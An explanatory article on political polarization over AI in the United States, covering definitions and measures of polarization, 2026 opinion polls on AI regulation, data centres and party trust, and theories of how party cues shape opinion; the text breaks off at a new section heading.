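# Polarization in the public argument about AI and its effect on safety policy

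## What polarization means and how it is measured

Polarization over artificial intelligence (AI) is the division of the public, experts and politicians into opposing sides on how fast AI should develop, which of its dangers deserve attention and what governments should do about them. For decades the argument stayed within a small circle of researchers. It reached the general public after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has since reached legislatures, where new rules need a majority. Most research on political division, along with its standard definitions, comes from the United States, which has two large parties and decades of surveys asking voters the same questions. The definitions need some adjustment for other countries.

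### What the argument is about, and who takes part

The safety measures in dispute are rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The lightest require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) review that law's first year in *Trust but Verify*. Heavier proposals add testing before release, licences and a government power to block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills of this heavier type in Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican,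 would let regulators make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Some campaigners want to pause development of the most advanced systems. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, proposes a threshold for serious harm. It limits "catastrophic risk" to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

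Much of the fighting concerns preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws, in this case laws on AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would let the federal government block models and would also override the states. A vote against such a draft is therefore not necessarily a vote against safety measures.

Five groups do most of the arguing. Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control (existential risk), and want binding rules before companies build stronger systems. Ethics and present-harm critics focus on harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and deepfakes, and on the power of the companies behind it. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development will do far more good than harm and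 that most restrictions reduce human welfare. Industry consists of AI developers and the chipmakers, investors and businesses around them, and includes companies that propose rules for themselves and companies that lobby against nearly all rules. Party politicians write and vote on the laws, and tend to tie AI to their party's other concerns, such as jobs, children or competition with China.

These groups do not divide into two sides. In October 2026, safety advocates objected to a bill from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Groups with little else in common can also oppose similar policies. The reading list in Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* includes a civil-rights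 argument against President Trump's order on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that half a year later a safety group attacked a House draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, saying it did too little about advanced AI.

### Ways of being divided

Issue polarization means that people's positions on a question move apart or cluster at opposite ends. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) argue in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* that loud or rude argument is not evidence of it. People may also agree on one question and be divided on another. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026), which compares 155 countries, points out that a questionnaire built around the Western left–right divide can make a country look united when its people disagree about something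 else, such as the role of religion in law.

Wide disagreement alone does not produce lasting sides. DiMaggio and colleagues describe a hypothetical country where everyone takes an extreme position on every question but picks which extreme by flipping a coin. Each question would split the country in half, but people who disagreed on one question would be as likely as not to agree on the next, so nobody could organize a movement around more than one cause. DiMaggio and colleagues expected this country to have gridlock but no civil strife. Conflict becomes more likely when people's opinions on different questions are correlated, and when those opinions also correlate with an identity they already care about.

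In American politics that identity is usually a party. Partisan sorting means that positions on an issue come to line up with party membership, even if the overall spread of opinion does not change. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, illustrates this with a hypothetical electorate of 100 Democrats (70 liberals and 30 conservatives), 100 Republicans (30 liberals and 70 conservatives) and 100 independents, all moderates. If the 30 conservative Democrats and the 30 liberal Republicans swap parties, every Democrat is a liberal and every Republican a conservative, but the country has as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before. If instead the independents all become liberals or conservatives and join the parties in the old 70-to-30 mix, no moderates remain, but the parties are no better sorted than before.

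Electorates can sort when people change their opinion to fit their party, when they change their party to fit their opinion, or when older voters die and better-sorted younger ones replace them. Fiorina thinks the evidence favours change of opinion over change of party. Change of opinion seems especially likely for AI, since few voters have held a view on it long enough to leave a party over it.

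Political scientists disagree about whether Americans have only sorted or have also polarized. Fiorina says they have only sorted. Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013) argues that as voters sorted, they also moved away from the centre, so sorting and polarization are two sides of one phenomenon. Even if the two happened together in American history, one can happen without the other. A widening party divide on AI would therefore not by itself prove that Americans had moved further from each other.

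Affective polarization is the dislike and distrust that members of opposing groups feel toward each other, whatever their positions on the issues. In *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) trace it to party membership as a social identity, with an in-group and an out-group. They argue that it does not require extreme opinions and can grow even while disagreement over policy shrinks.

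The groups need not be parties. An identity camp is a group whose members treat a stance, here a stance on AI, as part of who they are and see the other side as opponents. The best-studied precedent is the "Leavers" and "Remainers" of Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, labels that nobody used before the campaign. In *Divided by the Vote*, Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020) argue that a shared opinion is not enough to make such a group. Its members must also identify with it, favour it and think badly of the other group, and their membership must affect how they judge other matters, such as the state of the economy.

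Most disagreements never divide people into opposing camps. In LSE's *How Brexit remade Britain's political identities* (2026), an interview about her later work, Hobolt gives three conditions for when they do. The issue must be prominent and split the public deeply; something must make people declare a side, as a referendum does; and the existing parties must fail to absorb the disagreement because their own leaders are divided over it. The third condition matters for AI because partisan sorting is likelier if the two American parties take clear and opposite positions, while camps that cut across party lines have more room to form if both stay split. AI has had no referendum, but posting online may have some of the same effect. *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement* points out that on the internet an opinion is often the only clue to which group a stranger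 belongs to.

### Three measures

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give a particular answer to a survey question. If 70% of one party's supporters and 55% of the other's favour a rule, the gap is 15 points. The measure is popular because anyone can read it off an ordinary poll, but it depends on where the pollster draws the line between support and opposition. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10 every supporter of one party answers 6 and every supporter of the other answers 5. If the pollster counts anything above 5 as support, the gap is 100 points even though the two groups nearly agree.

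The variance measures the spread of opinion across everyone, regardless of party. Respondents place themselves on a scale, often from 0 to 10, as in the discussion experiments of Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*. The analyst takes the average answer, works out how far each person is from it, squares those distances and averages the squares:

variance = sum of (answer − average answer)² ÷ number of people

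The variance of answers on a scale from 0 to 10 is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 25 when half the people answer 0 and half answer 10. Researchers working from a sample usually divide by the number of people minus one, which makes little difference in a survey of thousands. The variance does not change if an enthusiast and a sceptic swap views, so Goyal and colleagues add a rank correlation to detect such swaps. They also note that scholars have not agreed on the best mathematical definition of polarization, and cite a review that lists nine.

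The feeling thermometer measures affective polarization. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the analyst subtracts the other party's rating from that of the respondent's own party. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. Looking at both ratings helps show whether a gap widened because people warmed to their own side or cooled toward the other. The same question works for any two groups, including camps in the AI argument. The thermometer relies on what people choose to report, and few feel pressure to hide their dislike of political opponents, so Iyengar and colleagues also describe tests of unconscious bias and games in which players share out money. Those methods have a short history, while the thermometer has been in use long enough to show change over time.

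### A worked example

In a hypothetical survey, ten people from Party A and ten from Party B say whether the government should test powerful AI models before companies release them. They answer on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and any answer above 5 counts as support. Some time later, the same people answer the question again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | eight answer 8, two answer 3 | ten answer 8 |
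| Party B | eight answer 8, two answer 3 | six answer 8, four answer 3 |
| Support in A and in B | 80% and 80% | 100% and 60% |
| Partisan gap | 0 points | 40 points |
| Average of all twenty | 7 | 7 |
| Variance of all twenty | 4 | 4 |

Two sceptics in Party A now support testing, and two supporters in Party B now oppose it. The partisan gap has grown from zero to 40 percentage points, but the variance is still 4. Both before and after, sixteen people answer 8 and four answer 3, so the average is 7. Sixteen people are one point from the average and four are four points from it. The squared distances add up to 16 + 64 = 80, and 80 divided by 20 people is 4.

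The variance is now split differently within and between the parties. At first, both parties have the same average, so all the variance comes from disagreement within them. Afterwards, Party A averages 8 and Party B averages 6, and one of the four units of variance, or a quarter, lies between the parties. In a country with many parties, this share is often more useful than the gap between any two of them.

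The variance can also rise while the partisan gap stays the same. If all sixteen supporters in the first survey moved up to 10 and all four opponents moved down to 0, the variance would rise from 4 to 16 and the partisan gap would still be zero. Thermometer ratings can also change while everybody keeps the same view of testing. If people still give their own party 75 but their average rating of the other party falls from 45 to 20, the gap in warmth grows from 30 to 55.

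Very different publics can also have the same variance. Ten people at 3 and ten at 7 have a variance of 4, as does the public in the table, but they are evenly split, while the public in the table has a four-to-one majority. For this reason DiMaggio and colleagues paired the variance with kurtosis, a statistic built on fourth powers that falls to −2 when opinion forms two equal and separate clusters. The evenly split public has a kurtosis of −2, and the one in the table has a kurtosis of 0.25.

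### How a majority and a party divide can coexist

In the example's second survey, 80% of respondents want testing, including most people in each party, but the parties are 40 points apart. A newspaper could accurately report either "broad agreement on AI testing" or "parties split on AI testing."

If the parties are of equal size, each party's support lies half the gap away from the overall figure, one above it and one below. With 80% support overall, the gap cannot exceed 40 points, because no party can go above 100%, so both parties must have a majority in favour. With 55% support overall, any gap of more than 10 points puts one party below half. The variance of answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on overall support, so it does not show how the parties differ. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, writes it as p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. At 80% support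 it is 0.16 whether the dissenting fifth is spread evenly or belongs entirely to one party.

There are also political reasons. People who agree on a goal may disagree about the means, for instance whether Washington or the states should run tests that they all favour. Politicians who want similar things may still compete for credit. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer ran two opinion pieces about the 2028 election, one by the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran and one by the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan. As Hashim and colleagues summarize them, both call for safeguards, and each presents them as something the writer's own party should offer voters.

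Fiorina holds that politicians and activists sort first and that the attentive part of the public follows later, so a fight in Congress may start well before ordinary supporters divide, if they divide at all. Views on AI are also less settled than a single poll answer suggests. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, review research in which the same person has both hopes and fears about AI. They expect people's opinions to become more consistent with one another once parties compete over an issue and leaders keep sending signals about it. Until then, someone who hopes for new medicines and fears a loss of control can truthfully say yes to a question about either, and a pollster can find a majority saying yes to each.

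## What surveys show about party and opinion on AI

Polls from universities, news organizations and research institutes in 2026 agree that majorities of Democrats and Republicans want the U.S. government to do more about AI, and that the Democratic majority is larger. Their results differ on which party voters trust on AI, and the size of the partisan gap depends heavily on the question. All of the polls surveyed only Americans.

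### Two majorities about 20 points apart

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults the same questions twice in 2026. It surveyed 1,330 people between February 17 and March 20, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Of these, 1,241 answered both times. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, meaning that if it were repeated many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.5 points of the result from asking every adult.

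In June and July, 68% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 65% in the spring, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The partisan gap was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer.

Smaller groups have larger margins of error, and a gap between two groups includes the uncertainty of both. The summer wave included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. After allowing for the survey's weighting, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 7 points, so the true gap could be as low as 15 points or as high as 29. The gap is real, but its two-point change since the spring could easily be chance, as could the small rise in the overall figure.

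Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans share the accelerationists' view that the government has regulated AI too much. The gap between the parties comes mostly from the 31% of Republicans who think the amount of regulation is about right, compared with 12% of Democrats.

AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found a party gap of the same size on a different question. It surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026), so the Republicans who hold this view might not be a majority.

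With a stricter threshold, Republican concern falls clearly below half. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a September 18–21 poll. This 24-point gap is close to the others.

The parties differ little on some aims. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans giving those answers. In late September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. That 86% must include most Republicans. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach,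 Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center sample in which Republicans and people who lean Republican are about 43% of adults. Even if all of the 14% who did not support the standards belonged to that group, about two-thirds of the group would still support them.

### Opinion that moved in parallel

Opinion can also change a great deal without the parties moving apart. The Annenberg researchers asked people whether they would oppose or support new data centres in their area, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Opposition rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, going from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

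Unlike the change on regulation, the rise in opposition to local data centres is far too large to be due to chance. The estimated overall rise is between 7 and 17 points. People who answered both times moved about as much as the whole sample, so a different mix of respondents does not explain it. Republicans opposed local data centres by 39% to 28% in the spring and by 54% to 19% in the summer. The partisan gap shrank from 18 points to 15, a change within the margin of error.

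Other pollsters have recorded the same trend. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in September, 65% of 1,000 respondents opposed a data centre in their community and 11% supported one. Republicans opposed one by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement were opposed by 42% to 25%.

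Opposition to a data centre is weak evidence of someone's views on AI safety measures, though. The reasons people gave the UMass pollsters included environmental damage, disruption, utility bills and a general distrust of AI and the industry. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre for any of the first three reasons without having a view on whether the government should test AI models.

### Questions on which party matters more

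Democrats and Republicans differ more on AI regulation when a question involves other countries. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted May 15–18, 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points. In that poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. On whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries or act alone, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose acting alone. Voters as a whole split 51% to 49%.

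Competition with China also divides respondents by party. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. In an AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

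How a poll question mentions China also affects the results. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters chose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. They could assume that a careful country might still stay ahead. In the Politico question, respondents had to accept that caution might mean falling behind, and the large majority for caution disappeared. Any safety measure that opponents can present as helping China is likely to lose support in the same way.

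Opinions of AI companies have also begun to divide by party. The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened in the Republican direction for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic, first ranked in 2026, had a gap of one point.

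In the poll the newspaper summarised, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. The newspaper's statement that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies therefore goes too far. The nine-point gap between the parties is smaller than the gaps on regulation and pace in the Annenberg and AP-NORC surveys.

Democrats also have less faith than Republicans in the government they want to act on AI. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had a lot of or some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a survey from February 2026, describes this as a change from the earlier pattern. The survey took place a year into Trump's second term, and the most likely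 reason for the change is that Democrats were thinking of his administration as the regulator. Meanwhile, the two parties had become equally concerned about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. People who are equally worried about AI can thus have quite different views of who should be in charge of it.

### Which party voters trust

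Polls reported in September 2026 variously found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI, that Democrats had a large lead, and, a few days later, that most people preferred neither party. Four polls published figures, which are easiest to compare side by side.

| Poll | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July 6–12 | 1,793 adults | 21% | 24% | 55% |
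| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac, published September 29 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |

The last column combines everyone who did not name a party, including people who did not answer. Much of the disagreement between polls comes from how easy pollsters made it not to name one. Pew asked which party people agreed with on AI policy and offered "don't agree with either party" as an answer, which 51% chose. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job. Quinnipiac's interviewers recorded "no difference" only when a respondent volunteered it, and 13% did (Quinnipiac University, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). In the Times/Siena poll, 82% of voters named a party (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Axios,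 2026), so that question probably left little room for a neutral answer too.

Wording explains why so many people in two of the polls picked a side, but not why they picked different ones. On AI, Republicans led by two points in the Times/Siena poll, which is within its margin of error, while Democrats led by 13 in the Quinnipiac poll. A Quinnipiac sample that favored Democrats in general would not explain this difference, because the Democrats' lead was smaller in that poll than in the Times/Siena poll on both the economy (six points to seven) and immigration (three to seven).

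Trump's remarks may have had some influence, since he attacked "so-called doomers" online in the week the Times/Siena figures came out. But AP-NORC, polling near the end of the month, found a two-point difference between the parties when people could reject both. More plausibly, many voters have no settled preference, and small differences in phrasing and timing decide which party they name when pressed.

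Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for the Democrats, consistent with Quinnipiac's finding. In its survey of 1,074 likely voters on September 16, 17 and 20, which had a margin of error of 3 points, 64% wanted the government to regulate AI and 26% preferred to leave it to the free market. Likely voters are a narrower group than registered voters, who are a narrower group than all adults, and people who seldom vote may be less ready to name a party. Sponsorship probably explains little of the difference between polls. A newspaper, a news agency, a university and a research centre sponsored the four polls in the table, and Rasmussen pays for its own.

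An NBC News survey earlier in the year had results similar to Pew's. It polled 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 and found that voters did not trust either party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### AI compared with other issues

More people side with neither party on AI than on most other issues. In the Pew survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI, compared with 33% on the budget deficit, 25% on crime and 21% on immigration. YouGov's table *Party Handling of Issues* shows the same pattern. On AI, 18% thought the Democrats did a better job and 20% the Republicans, while 30% rated them about the same and 33% were not sure. On the economy, 19% rated them about the same and 14% were not sure.

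AI also ranks low among the subjects that people raise themselves. Pew asked half of its respondents to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. Only 2% named technology or AI, while 27% named the economy. Yet when Pew asked about AI directly, 49% were very concerned about its role in the economy. Politicians have little to fear from an opinion that people express only when asked, and they are free to take either side.

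In the spring wave, the Annenberg researchers also compared AI with established issues by asking whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job as president than Trump on each of eight subjects. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points. The same people were only 24 points apart on whether government had done too little.

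Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) treats the 65-point gap as a sign of relative calm because it was the smallest among the eight issues. The gaps on the economy, immigration, inflation and health care were 75 or 76 points. AI also had the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24%. But the center's spring tables show a 66-point gap on lowering the cost of prescription drugs, so AI was about as partisan as an issue on which politicians have made promises for decades.

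Far more Republicans thought the government had done too little on AI (53%) than thought Harris would have done better (8%). Naming the two politicians turned a question about regulation largely into one about whom people had voted for. Asking only the Harris question could suggest that the country is bitterly divided over AI regulation, but leaving it out could hide how quickly opinion on AI can become partisan.

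### What wording and sponsors do to the results

Even when a question names no politicians, small changes to it, such as adding a middle answer, can move the results by more than a typical margin of error. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% of 1,397 adults opposed an AI data centre in their community, as Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reported. The Annenberg survey, which overlapped with that month, found 49%, because 30% of its respondents chose to neither support nor oppose one. Comparing Quinnipiac's March figure with Annenberg's summer figure would suggest that opposition had fallen, although Annenberg's own figures show a large rise.

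Offering a "not sure" option can have a smaller effect on poll results. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll in September, a similar 64% thought the pace too fast, but 27% thought it about right and 8% too slow, which left almost nobody undecided. People who would have said they were unsure may have chosen one of those two answers instead. Opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

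Advocacy groups commission many of the polls that campaigners quote. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, surveyed 2,000 adults for its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). It asked whether dangerous uses of AI were likely in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. The question mentioned no benefits, and 63% said yes. It then asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, without mentioning any cost, and 76% agreed.

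These one-sided questions may not have inflated the results by much, since Quinnipiac found even higher support for independent standards with a question that mentioned they might slow AI down. Question design is a bigger problem in polls on stronger measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until companies could prove it safe. When Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll offered four choices about what companies should do, only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who accept a pause when offered nothing milder seem to prefer a slowdown.

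*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for regulation, calls partisan differences "negligible", a stronger claim than independent pollsters make. It also reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative. "Negligible" is compatible with Balara's six-point gap on protecting the public, but not with the gaps of more than 20 points in the Annenberg, AP-NORC and YouGov polls. Comparing only the most popular policy in each party hides differences in how many people support it.

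Survey answers are most confusing on who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while a third were not sure. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that voters trust the states over Washington by more than three to one. These findings may both be true, since people could want Washington to lead and still trust the states more. Fox News offered more choices in its December 2025 poll, and voters split among the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%).

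### Whether party is the main dividing line

Party may look like the main division only because pollsters always report it. The table below uses the summer Annenberg survey to compare differences by party with differences by age and AI use. Non-users had not used AI in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. Each figure is the difference in percentage points between the two groups at the top of the column, and a minus sign means the second group was higher.

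| Answer | Democrats vs Republicans | Non-users vs heavy users | Aged 18–29 vs 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little on AI | 22 | 8 | 4 |
| Opposes new data centres nearby | 15 | 4 | 13 |
| AI will be bad for the U.S. overall | 5 | 25 | 17 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 16 | 1 | 19 |
| AI will be bad for education | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| AI will be bad for the environment | 21 | 8 | 32 |
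| AI will be bad for privacy | 9 | −1 | 8 |

Party is clearly the largest divide in opinion on what the government should do about AI. It makes little difference to what people expect AI to do to the country, where the gap by AI use is five times as large as the gap by party. In the survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the United States, compared with 54% of people who never use it. People who like AI may use it more, or using it may reassure them, and the survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The age and AI-use groups are small enough that differences below about 10 points may be due to chance.

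Age is harder to interpret because the difference between young and old changes direction with the question, and there may be no single generational view of AI. Young adults expected more harm than older ones in every row of the table. AP-NORC's respondents under 30 were also more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60. Yet in Balara's report on the May Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Younger voters were also less likely to call regulation urgent. In a survey of 2,064 adults that month, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, the reverse of the Annenberg pattern.

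Age and gender also overlap with party. On the Times/Siena poll's question of which party to trust with AI, Republicans trailed by 32 points among voters aged 18 to 29 and led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by six among women. Some of the apparent party gap may therefore reflect age or gender, and vice versa. Separating them would require comparing, for example, young Republicans with young Democrats.

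Education may divide opinion on data centres more than party does. In Emerson's summer poll, 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed them, compared with 37% of those whose education ended with high school. That 42-point gap is nearly three times the partisan gap Annenberg found on the same subject.

Independents are the hardest group to measure. In its spring release, Annenberg reported that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little, but its August tables put the figure for the same wave at 61%. The first figure was based on 115 people and the second on 162, because the researchers had since counted respondents who had not given a party as independents. The figures for Democrats and Republicans stayed the same.

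## How party cues can turn a shared worry into a partisan position

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, but many have not decided which party they trust to do it. Politicians can shift such unsettled opinion through party cues, which are signals from a party or its leaders about where their side stands. Americans of both parties were once concerned about the environment and, briefly, willing to accept strict measures against COVID-19. Leaders then sent opposing cues and their supporters divided, which took about twenty years on the environment and about six months on COVID-19. The parties are closer on AI, partly because neither has settled on a position yet.

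### How a cue reaches voters

An issue first has to become prominent enough that party leaders need a position on it. If the two parties' leaders then take opposite positions, supporters who follow politics closely learn which one is their party's, and many adopt it. The partisan gap widens among these supporters first. Less attentive supporters hear less of the argument and move later or not at all.

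The standard theory of this process comes from the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* divides opinion formation into receiving, accepting and sampling messages. People who follow the news more closely receive more political messages. People accept or reject the messages they receive largely according to who sent them. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind. In this account, few people work out an opinion from the evidence, because there are too many issues to study. Most borrow the views of politicians they trust.

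According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the theory predicts that when leaders agree, support for their position rises with political knowledge (the mainstream effect). When they disagree, it predicts that the best-informed members of each party will be furthest apart (the polarization effect).

Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, uses a speech by Richard Nixon to illustrate how opinion shifts when commentators agree. In late summer 1971 the Republican president unexpectedly announced wage and price controls, and commentators of all political views praised them. Researchers at Columbia University happened to be surveying political activists at the time. Support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while Democratic activists, who mostly favoured controls already, hardly changed their views. Support among the public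 as a whole rose by about 10 points over the following weeks.

Two examples in Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) make it unlikely that well-informed people generally reach their party's position by reasoning from its values. In 2007, with a Republican president running a budget deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit very important. In 2011, with a Democratic president running one, Republicans were more likely to. Both times the difference was largest among the best informed, and it is hard to see which party values would have reversed when the presidency changed parties. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the Vietnam War as the government's case for it dominated the news, while highly informed liberals, who were already hearing antiwar leaders, turned against it.

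Opposing party cues can reduce overall support for a popular measure even when they are equally strong. Suppose 70% of each party's supporters favour testing AI models before release, until Party A's leaders endorse testing and Party B's leaders reject it. Suppose also that 40% of supporters notice their leaders' position, and that half of those who notice and disagree change their minds. In Party A, only the 30% who opposed testing can be won over, so support rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 30 = 6 points, to 76%. In Party B, the 70% who favoured testing can be turned against it, so support falls by 14 points, to 56%. The parties are now 20 points apart, and 14 of those points come from the fall in Party B. If the parties are equal in size, overall support has dropped from 70% to 66%.

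### When supporters do not follow

Twenty years after his book, Zaller thought he had exaggerated how much leaders shape opinion. Politicians often choose positions by guessing what voters will think at the next election, which he calls latent opinion. It may differ greatly from what voters tell pollsters today. Kennedy privately expected to fail in Vietnam, but he believed voters would not re-elect him if he let it fall to communism, although polls at the time showed no strong public commitment to defending it. A leader's cue can therefore partly reflect the opinion the leader expects voters to hold. A politician who expects voters to be angry about AI in 2028 has a reason not to campaign against safety measures in 2026, whatever donors want.

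People also resist cues on questions they care about deeply. Zaller's main example is abortion, for which he cites research by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that followed the same Americans from 1982 to 1997. Their views on abortion were almost as stable as their party loyalty, and only nine of 935 people had no opinion at the start. The correlation between opinion and party still rose from 0.07 to 0.22, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. But much of this came from people changing party to fit their view of abortion, the reverse of what cue theory predicts. Women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, tended to do this, while men were more likely to change their view to fit their party.

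The abortion case also changed Zaller's mind about where party positions come from. In 1992 he had given experts a large role. But on abortion, feminists and religious conservatives, not experts, won the parties over to opposite positions by fighting for influence over nominations. Established members of each party resisted at first.

Even people who adopt their leaders' position may not care much about it. Zaller cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans repeat the party line to pollsters but give it little weight when they vote. Party cues can also have little effect outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) found that cues in real news coverage barely change most people's views on policy. *Do voters follow?* reports on a four-wave panel survey of Norwegian voters before, during and after the government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. It found that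 cues had modest effects and that supporters of different parties mostly moved in the same direction.

Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that telling people more about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. Party cues also have less influence on beliefs that people learned from someone other than a politician. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more doubtful about global warming, but following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution, which presumably came from church or family.

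In most respects AI looks like an easy subject for party cues, because few voters know the details of any proposal and many tell pollsters they are unsure. People with a personal stake may be the exception, such as parents worried about chatbots or workers who have lost a job to AI. If they come to feel as strongly about AI as some voters do about abortion, they could change parties over it rather than follow their party's cues.

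### How environmental policy became partisan

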